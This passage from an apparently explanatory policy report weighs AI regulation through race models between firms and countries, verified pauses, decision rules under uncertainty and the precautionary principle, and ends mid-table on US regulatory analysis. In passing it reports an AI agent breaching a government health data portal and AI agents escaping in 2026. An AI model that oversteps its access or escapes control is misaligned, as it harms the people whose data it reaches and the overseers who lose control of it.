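The case for speed is strongest when people would learn nothing from more time. In one simulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, and leaves capability research alone, avoids this drawback. If the safety research fails, customers lose some service, but nobody is exposed to a dangerous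 model for longer.

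## How does competition between firms and countries change the comparison?

Moving computing power to safety research lowers the risk in a model where every developer obeys the rule, but real developers have rivals, some in countries where the rule doesn't apply. Competition can raise p by pushing firms to take more risk under light rules, and it can lower e by shifting risky development to places that strict rules don't cover.

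### Firms that race each other

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

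If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of them into speed. To see why, consider a simplified contest in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm without rivals will win anyway, so going faster can't improve its chance. If one of two equal firms raises its speed by 10 per cent, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, which is nearly twice as large a gain relative to its starting chance. As more resources go into speed, AGI in the model arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

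Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms do this because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

In an invented example, two firms compete for a $100 billion prize, which the winner collects only if AGI does not cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent, and it would cost each firm $600 billion. A firm certain to win would expect to lose $40 billion. A firm that stays out while the other races expects to lose $120 billion, because it bears the risk with no chance of the prize. If both race with equal chances of winning, each expects to lose $80 billion. So a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, although both would prefer that neither did. Staying out would be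 the better choice only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to less than about 13 per cent.

Several policies can change these incentives, though none works in every market. If one firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down as well. A public AI project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. The effect of limiting computing power is less predictable. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes a catastrophe more likely in a crowded market, but can make one less likely when there are only a few firms, because they can use the resources for safety work as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

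This changes the account of licensing, where lost competition counted only as a drawback. If having fewer firms makes the race safer, losing competition also has a benefit, and an analyst has to weigh the two. But the result about fragmentation assumes a fixed pool of resources, and real start-ups often bring in new money. The model is also purely theoretical, so it can't show whether today's market is above or below the critical size.

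Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model helps explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The FTC's chairman suspects such companies of wanting to keep competitors out. Either motive could lead to the same public statement, so the proposed rule is better evidence. If it would slow its sponsor as much as its rivals, that suggests the company wants relief from the race, whereas a rule that mainly burdens newcomers suggests it wants to keep them out.

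### When is the race between countries a prisoner's dilemma?

A government can impose one rule on every firm in its territory, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gains F and the other gains S. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by d, which represents catastrophic risk.

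A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. This pays if:

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > d

The race is then a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If d is larger than the left-hand side, the race becomes a coordination game, in which neither country wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to.

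The table uses invented values, with F at 100, S at 40 and x at 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 12 before the danger is subtracted.

| | Danger d = 5 | Danger d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

With d at 5, a country can get 77 instead of 70 by accelerating while the other holds back. With d at 20, it would get only 62, so mutual restraint is stable once it exists. A greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided both governments recognise it. The RAND model assumes that they agree on the size of the danger. If one of them believed that d was 5, it would accelerate, and the other would follow even if it knew that d was higher.

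A country always follows an accelerating rival in this model because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Following is worth 12 in the example, so if the second country's acceleration added more than 12 to the danger, that country would do better to hold back even though its rival was accelerating. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of equal danger among those that future work could change, and it may be the most important one for a government considering strict rules on its own.

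They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and each pace earns some return until then. Suppose d is 5 and each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, cooperation holds as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 7, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if cheating is detectable.

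Researchers disagree about which game describes this competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a trust dilemma, in which a country does better to cooperate if it can trust its rival. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. In the RAND formula, the difference between winning and losing (F − S) and the danger (d) would then grow together. With x at 0.3, a larger prize supports racing only if d stays below a fifth of F − S.

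### A rule that only one country adopts

The invented strict regime breaks even at a 2 per cent probability of catastrophe because it removes 40 per cent of the risk, which assumes that it covers every dangerous developer. If a rival country ignores the rules, e, the share of risk removed, falls because the regime doesn't cover that country's developers. It falls further if development moves abroad, which climate economists call leakage. C rises if the home country also loses business. The table adds these effects one at a time, using A + peL − C with A at $0.1 trillion and L at $50 trillion.

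| What the rival does | e | C ($ trillion) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the same rule | 0.40 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Ignores the rule and accounts for 40% of the risk | 0.24 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| Also takes over some development, which brings back a quarter of the risk removed | 0.18 | 0.5 | 4.4% |
| Also wins $0.1 trillion of business from the home country | 0.18 | 0.6 | 5.6% |

In the last three rows, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits at any probability in the 0.4 to 2 per cent range implied by the forecasters' medians. If the catastrophe would kill 340 million of the country's own people, however, L is $3,400 trillion and the break-even probability in the last row falls to about 0.08 per cent, which is below that range. A cheaper rule may also have a lower break-even probability. The quarter-strength version of the regime, which delivers half the risk reduction for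 a quarter of the net cost, would break even at about 2.8 per cent with the same leakage.

Whether developers move abroad also depends on the kind of rule. A requirement to test containment gives them little reason to leave and makes the work that stays in the country safer, whereas a cap on computing power gives them a strong reason to leave. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does with American developers. Such rules don't cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratories abroad.

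Leakage of more than 100 per cent would make e negative. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how this could happen even if no company moves. The model adds a rival country, six months behind the leader, to the earlier scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The rival advances by doing its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the rival needs twelve months rather than six to catch up. The next table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the leader restrains itself and the rival doesn't.

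| Rule in the leading country | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Developers do research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
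| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling on monthly risk would lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if the leader had no rival. With a rival, the ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 per cent, which makes e about −0.2. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are already dangerous, which gives the rival time to reach the same level. A pause at the start removes more than 60 per cent of the risk because both countries' systems are still fairly weak.

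The last column is worse in every row, and much worse for the three rules that reduce the risk in the first column. In the first column, the winner makes the other country's AI safe, perhaps by using its own system for defence. If that doesn't happen, strict rules at home accomplish little unless the rival also becomes safer. Sharing safety research could help a great deal. If the rival adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the pause would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 94 per cent.

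Secrecy about capabilities has a similar effect. When Gan halves the rate at which the rival absorbs the leader's ideas, the leader can pause for about fifteen months without losing its lead, and the probability in the first column falls from 29 to 18 per cent. These results come from a scenario with assumed inputs, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. They still suggest that a country planning to regulate alone should protect its models from theft and publish what it learns about safety.

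### How long could both countries hold back?

A pause by both countries avoids the danger of being overtaken. In the more favourable version of Gan's model, a joint pause of two years lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7 per cent, and one of three years to 2.3 per cent. But each country would gain most if the other paused while it secretly continued. Gan asks how long inspections could prevent this.

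1. **Cheating is tempting.** In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race.
2. **Inspections make cheating risky.** If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying.
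3. **Inspections cost money.** Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a joint pause. At the assumed price of monitoring, this buys enough deterrence only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat.
4. **The available time shrinks.** Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it starts. At first it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year it would need 8.6, and after two years 5.7.

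Once a pause has lasted 18.9 months, the time available falls below 6.9 months. From then on, at least one country would refuse to pay for the inspections needed, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
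| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Five years is therefore a long time for a pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. The last row is also discouraging, because governments worry most about falling behind when the race is close. If monitoring cost half as much, however, even these closely matched countries could start an agreement.

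The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. When the game uses the scenario's own 80 per cent risk from racing, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to do so isn't credible. When the starting danger is 25 per cent instead of 75, a joint pause is worth less and the agreement lasts only a few days at the original monitoring cost. Even with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

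In the model, cheaper inspections would help negotiators most. Limiting the growth in computing power during a pause would directly extend the time available. Repeated agreements could also help, because a country that expects to negotiate again has more to lose by cheating. False alarms and private information could make agreement harder.

### Controls that weaken over time

Agreements between two governments don't bind anyone else. Once a developer has shown that an AI system can do something, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND study, models actors who acquire a dangerous capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more of them want it and the government has more people to watch, so controls can fail even if the policy never changes.

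Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today and that the cost halves every year. In ten years it will cost about $1 million. With a control that tripled the cost, the capability would reach any given price about nineteen months later, but the cost would keep falling. If each actor who could afford the capability cost $1 million a year to monitor, and the number of such actors grew from 10 to 10,000, the total monitoring cost would rise from $10 million to $10 billion a year.

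In the cost-benefit formula, e shrinks and C grows as the rule gets older. If the strict regime removed 40 per cent of the risk at first but nothing by the end of the decade, it would remove about 20 per cent on average, and the break-even probability would double to 4 per cent even if enforcement costs did not rise. An analyst who judges a rule by its first-year effect will overestimate its value.

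Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing give governments limited time, which they should use to build other defences. Someone who wants to build a weapon with an AI model's advice also needs physical materials and equipment, which may stay scarce even after the model is widely available. For biological misuse, the best long-term rules may therefore be those on laboratories and suppliers. Such rules offer less protection against loss of control, because an AI system could do damage without these materials.

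### Would strict rules cede the lead to China?

The case for light rules is that China could overtake the United States while American developers wait for approval. President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence would be militarily decisive and wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". A government that shares this view should include the possible loss of the lead in C. Suppose the lead is worth $5 trillion and a strict rule raises the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. This adds $0.5 trillion to C. If the rival also accounts for 40 per cent of the catastrophic risk, the break-even probability rises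 from 3.3 to 7.5 per cent.

How much a rule raises that chance depends on how long it delays developers. In Gan's scenario, the leader could stop for almost a year without being overtaken, so a single three-month review would leave it ahead. If developers had to stop for every new generation of models, the delays would add up and the lead could disappear. A disclosure law that doesn't delay development hardly affects the race. The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to long pauses by one country, but a weak one to most of the laws that American states have passed.

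Safety may also strengthen the leader. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete over many years for the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles recurring accidents well could overtake one that built the best systems first. For example, if AI adds 3 per cent a year to both economies but accidents take away 1 percentage point in one and 0.5 in the other, the safer country would make up for a one-year delay in about four years and be 8 per cent ahead after twenty.

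This reasoning works if the race continues after someone reaches AGI. If the winner gains permanent military dominance, the slower country can never catch up. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how decisive reaching AGI first would be. Someone who thinks it would be very decisive has a stronger reason to try to win, but also a stronger reason to want an agreement, because the other country might win instead.

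Cooperation between the US and Chinese governments is modest for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026, and that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Five days later, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China confirmed both but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

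The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down, because accidents can cross borders. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached one of its government's health data portals. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. An American reporting law would therefore have some value abroad as well as at home.

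The announced terms don't limit what either country may develop, and they are much weaker than the inspections in Gan's model. A channel for reporting one's own accidents can't reveal a secret programme. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. But he expects talks to help both governments understand the risks. In the RAND model, such an understanding could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, though each country would still need a way to check that the other was limiting its own development.

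## How should a government choose when it cannot settle on a probability?

Competition between countries can raise the strict regime's break-even probability from 2 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Published forecasts don't settle whether the real risk is above either figure, but a government still has to choose. Decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify, as Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out. Several competing rules can lead to opposite policies on the same facts.

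In the original version of the invented example, strict rules have a net cost of $0.4 trillion over ten years and remove 40 per cent of the risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the government thinks p is either 0.1 or 5 per cent but can't say which is more likely. Light rules have an expected loss of $0.05 trillion at the lower value and $2.5 trillion at the higher one. Strict rules have an expected loss, including their net cost, of $0.43 trillion at the lower value and $1.9 trillion at the higher one.

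| Rule | What the government compares ($ trillion) | Light | Strict | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | Average expected loss over both values of p | 1.28 | 1.17 | Strict |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the better choice | 0.6 | 0.38 | Strict |
| Maximin over expected losses | Expected loss if p is 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | Strict |
| Maximin over single outcomes | Total loss if the catastrophe happens | 50 | 50.4 | Light |
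| Maximax over expected losses | Expected loss if p is 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.43 | Light |

### What each rule assumes

If the government gives the two values equal odds, the strict regime comes out ahead by $0.11 trillion. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this practice arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the odds has no reason to think they are equal. The government could also apply equal odds differently, by treating p as equally likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent as between 1 and 5 per cent, because the top of each range is five times the bottom. Spreading the odds this way over the whole range gives an average p of about 1.25 per cent, and the strict regime then comes out behind by $0.15 trillion.

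Minimax regret appeals to officials who expect people to judge them in hindsight. If they choose light rules and p turns out to be 5 per cent, they will have forgone $0.6 trillion. If they choose strict rules and p turns out to be 0.1 per cent, they will have wasted $0.38 trillion. Minimax regret therefore favours strict rules, because their largest possible regret is smaller. In a choice between these two regimes, it always gives the same answer as equal odds on the two ends of the range, although it seems to need no probabilities. Both methods favour strict rules exactly when the midpoint of the range is above the break-even point.

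The choice under minimax regret can also depend on an option that the government rejects. Suppose a minister proposes subsidies for AI that would be worth $0.55 trillion but double the risk. If p is 0.1 per cent, the subsidies are the best policy, and the regret from choosing strict rules rises to $0.88 trillion. If p is 5 per cent, the subsidies have a regret of $2.55 trillion, so the government rejects them. But it also switches from strict rules to light ones, because light rules now have the smallest maximum regret, still $0.6 trillion.

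Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. If the cases are expected losses, the government acts as if the most pessimistic estimate, 5 per cent, were correct. It would make the same choice if the lower estimate were zero.

If maximin compares single outcomes, it favours light rules, because the worst outcome under either regime is the catastrophe and strict rules cost a further $0.4 trillion. This version of maximin gives no weight to making the catastrophe less likely. But if strict rules removed the risk completely, it would justify paying almost $50 trillion for them, even if the chance of catastrophe had been one in a billion. Few safety measures remove a risk completely, so this version is a poor guide to AI policy. A worst-case argument for strict rules has to compare expected losses instead, which requires an upper limit on p.

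### How the range for p can decide the answer

The next table keeps the same two regimes and changes only the range of probabilities. The third row uses estimates from the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Their estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent by 2100 come to about 0.02 and 2.9 per cent per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

| Range for p over the decade | Midpoint | Equal odds and minimax regret | Maximin over expected losses |
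|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% (invented example) | 2.55% | Strict | Strict |
| 0.4% to 2% (forecasters' medians) | 1.2% | Light | Tie |
| 0.02% to 2.9% (sceptical and concerned groups) | 1.5% | Light | Strict |

An advocate can therefore get the answer they want by choosing whose estimates to include. Maximin is the easiest to manipulate, because adding one pessimist can raise the top of the range. A government that claimed to know nothing about p would have to use a range of 0 to 100 per cent, and strict rules would win easily in both columns. Complete ignorance would then be a strong argument for regulation, which is hard to accept.

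Starting with the break-even point is safer. Sunstein recommends this when uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that people know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds within it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even without knowing where in that range they fall. The same reasoning can count against a rule. If a technology does $500 million of harm and its benefits are at least $600 million, a ban would be a mistake.

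If, in the example, the catastrophe would kill 340 million people, the break-even probability is about 0.03 per cent. That is below the range of 0.1 to 5 per cent, so strict rules have the lower expected loss at every probability in that range, and the government doesn't need a special decision rule. It needs one when the break-even probability falls inside the range, as it does when the loss is $50 trillion in output.

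### When Sunstein would plan for the worst

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for scientific proof before acting against a serious threat. Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option, including inaction, carries risks, so a government that tried to be cautious about all of them could not choose any option. For example, banning an AI system might prevent a disaster but also the discovery of a cure. In *Maximin* (2020), he adds that eliminating the worst cases is generally bad regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce wellbeing.

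He makes an exception for some catastrophes under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. This exception builds on three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between one option that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any odds, the second option seems sensible. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which stops people from inventing ever worse cases.

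Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite fear of loss would follow maximin. Their examples usually involve someone who turns down a near-certain fortune because of a tiny chance of ruin. Sunstein replies that these examples include probabilities, while the argument for maximin assumes there are none. Milton Friedman denied that such situations exist, because people's choices can always be treated as if they rested on probabilities. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't show that the numbers have any objective basis. Nor does inferring a probability from government spending, as Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis does, show that the probability has one.

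Sunstein takes two other objections to maximin more seriously. One is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, because experts can often at least put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. The other is that Rawls's second condition seldom holds when precautions are expensive. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A society that followed maximin for every possible catastrophe could spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for less extreme dangers that were 90 per cent likely.

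Sunstein therefore wants regulators to compare how much worse one option's worst case is with how much they would give up to avoid it. They can often make this comparison roughly, without probabilities. If allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it to avoid the $10 million loss would be foolish. In the invented AI example, the worst expected loss is $1.9 trillion under strict rules and $2.5 trillion under light rules, so maximin favors strict rules. But if strict rules also forfeit an expected $1 trillion of the windfall from the earlier example, their worst expected loss rises to $2.9 trillion, and maximin favors light rules instead. Sunstein calls such windfalls "miracles" and considers them a possible mirror image of worst cases.

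He still leans towards precaution, and thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be unwise. They will help people sleep better, he writes, and if there turn out to be too many of them, "well, so be it". This conclusion is weaker than the careful argument before it, because the hypothetical strict regime has a net cost of about $1,200 per person, which is a lot to pay for peace of mind if p is really 0.1 per cent. His comparison of worst cases with forgone gains is a better guide, and it supports cheap precautions much more clearly than expensive ones.

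Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, let alone assign probabilities. By contrast, a drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is. Maximin and minimax regret both need a list of possible outcomes, so they don't solve this problem. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that rules based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody foresaw, and that some harm is inevitable as society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses. Such rules suit harms that society can survive and learn from, but they offer little protection against an irreversible first accident.

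### Does international law require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI's existential risk.

1. **The precautionary principle covers AI.** Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The declaration concerns the environment, but later treaties apply similar reasoning to public health and biotechnology.
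2. **The threat is serious enough.** Many leading AI experts fear irreversible harm, and proof might arrive too late to help.
3. **The principle requires action.** In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a duty of due diligence. It held that the duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient.
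4. **The right to life leads to the same duty.** The United Nations Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. In a 2022 case, it considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. States also have to control private companies whose activities endanger life.

The first and third steps are the most open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and at least one scholar thinks it applies only to the environment. On a weaker reading, the principle permits states to act but doesn't oblige them to, which could still help a government that regulates foreign AI developers. In a case about asbestos, the organization's appeal body ruled that a state may base health rules on the views of a respected minority of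 scientists. That ruling could help the government answer a trade complaint.

The strongest reading of the precautionary principle would reverse the burden of proof. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before selling it, which would amount to a licence requirement. Druzin and colleagues consider this reversal logical because developers know most about their own products, but they accept that it doesn't yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

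Even if states have a duty to act, that duty doesn't determine how strict regulation should be. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and a disclosure law with serious enforcement might be enough. They also distinguish cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. Cost-effectiveness analysis can identify the cheapest way to remove, say, 40 per cent of the risk, but the government must still decide whether 40 per cent is the right amount. The right to life doesn't settle this, because it also protects people who would die waiting for a treatment that regulation delays. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life.

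### McGinnis's case against regulating existential risk

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the American law professor John McGinnis calls the case against current regulation of AI for existential risks "overwhelming". He argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He also argues that rules in one country might give rogue nations an advantage over democracies, and that a treaty would fail because nobody could verify that other countries had stopped forbidden research. He would instead subsidise the development of safe AI, which he thinks would also teach people more about the dangers.

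Most of this argument concerns e, the term in the cost-benefit formula for the share of the risk that a rule removes. If regulators restrict the wrong research, e is close to zero, and if they help a reckless rival, it can be negative. These are serious objections to a ban on particular lines of research, but they have less force against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover developers based on revenue and computing power and don't require an official to predict which ideas will prove dangerous. His claim about verification is also too sweeping. In Gan's model, inspections can sustain a pause for more than a year under some assumptions, though under others no agreement is possible.

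According to Druzin and colleagues, McGinnis also argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus that the existential risk is real, and he would postpone regulation until officials know more. But disagreement among experts widens the range for p without making p low. Matthew Tokson (2024) imagines government scientists who can't quantify the danger of a new technology, although most researchers in the field think it is likely to be remarkably dangerous. He argues that policymakers should address such risks now. Postponing is reasonable if better evidence will arrive while the government can still act on it. McGinnis believed the danger wasn't imminent, which made this easier to assume in 2022 than it is after the escapes of AI agents in 2026.

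His proposal for subsidies is harder to fault. At p = 2 per cent and a loss of $50 trillion, a $10 billion subsidy is worth its cost if it removes 1 per cent of the risk. But a subsidy wouldn't stop a careless developer from releasing a dangerous system, so it doesn't solve the externality problem. A government could fund the research and regulate as well.

McGinnis draws on Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* to criticize precaution, which he thinks ignores the benefits of innovation. Druzin and colleagues draw on the same book's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators should leave a large margin of safety against possible catastrophes whose probability is unknown, while choosing the least costly means. Neither the criticism nor the principle amounts to an overwhelming case against regulation or a general case for the strictest rules.

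### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that a large enough disaster can justify any policy, however unlikely the disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in a 2007 online post. In a version Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one big enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet. Broughel thinks people use existential risk in a similar way, to shut down debate about what AI rules cost.

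One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a floor, such as one in a million. This lets a government dismiss the mugger's threat, but the size of a probability depends on how people divide up the risk. A 1 per cent risk over a decade is only about one in nine million per hour. A thousand separate dangers, each just under the floor, could add up to almost one in a thousand. The floor therefore has to apply to the total risk over the whole period that a decision covers.

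Another remedy, known as bounded utility, is to cap how much any loss can count. The same kind of cap made the dismal theorem finite. If the loss from human extinction is capped at $80,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction makes the invented strict regime worth about $0.03 trillion, far less than its net cost of $0.4 trillion. The mugger fails because he can't keep raising his offer. Choosing the cap is difficult because people who want to count future generations will want a much higher one.

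Broughel would rely less on the cost-benefit calculation and demand evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He accepts that large spending may be legitimate if a proposal passes this test. Demanding evidence for the solution is sensible, but demanding it for the problem can be unreasonable, because nobody can demonstrate a first catastrophe before it happens. Taking the demand literally would mean treating the probability of catastrophe as zero until then. A fairer standard would accept evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as whether developers can contain their systems. Broughel himself expects early signs of trouble before any AI apocalypse.

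These remedies give little reason to dismiss a risk of 1 per cent. It is ten thousand times as high as a one-in-a-million floor, and people routinely insure against less likely events. The case for guarding against it doesn't depend on an astronomical loss either. But a 1 per cent risk doesn't justify every precaution. With $50 trillion at stake, the strict regime still loses $0.2 trillion. Someone who puts the true risk at one in a billion can fairly complain of a mugging, but the disagreement is then about the forecasts. The same complaint applies to a supporter of strict rules who accepts a tiny probability and relies on trillions of future lives to outweigh it.

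The objection is stronger when a policy is very unlikely to make a difference, even if the risk itself is not tiny. Using Shulman and Thornley's values, a $1 billion disclosure programme was worth its cost if it had one chance in 650,000 of preventing five billion deaths. Ordinary safety rules also rely on small probabilities, but they apply to many separate accidents. An airbag is very unlikely to save any particular driver, yet airbags in 10 million cars will almost certainly save some. The disclosure programme would almost certainly prevent no catastrophe, and nobody could measure whether its chance of success was one in 650,000 or one in 650 million. Its supporters would have a better argument if they could show that disclosure leads developers to find and fix failures they would otherwise have missed. A few years of incident reports could help test this.

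## Do governments count catastrophic risk when they assess AI rules?

Governments often have to analyse costs and benefits before they adopt a rule. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to do this. According to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an agency must submit a full analysis if it expects a rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm things such as jobs or public safety. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and rewrote in 2023. In 2025 it went back to the 2003 version.

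Whether an agency counts catastrophes can determine whether it has to do a full analysis of a rule. A disclosure rule that cost fifteen developers $17 million a year would be far below the threshold for a full analysis if the agency counted only that cost. But if the rule also cut the yearly chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one in 500,000, its expected benefit would be $100 million a year, which could be enough to require the analysis.

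### The 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with a lower rate as an extra test for effects on future generations | 2% by default |
| Effects on people abroad | Reported separately | Can enter the main analysis in some cases |
| Attitude to risk | Normally treats a sure loss and an uncertain loss with the same average as equally bad | Lets agencies allow for people's aversion to risk |
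| Break-even analysis | Recommended when important effects can't be measured | Kept |

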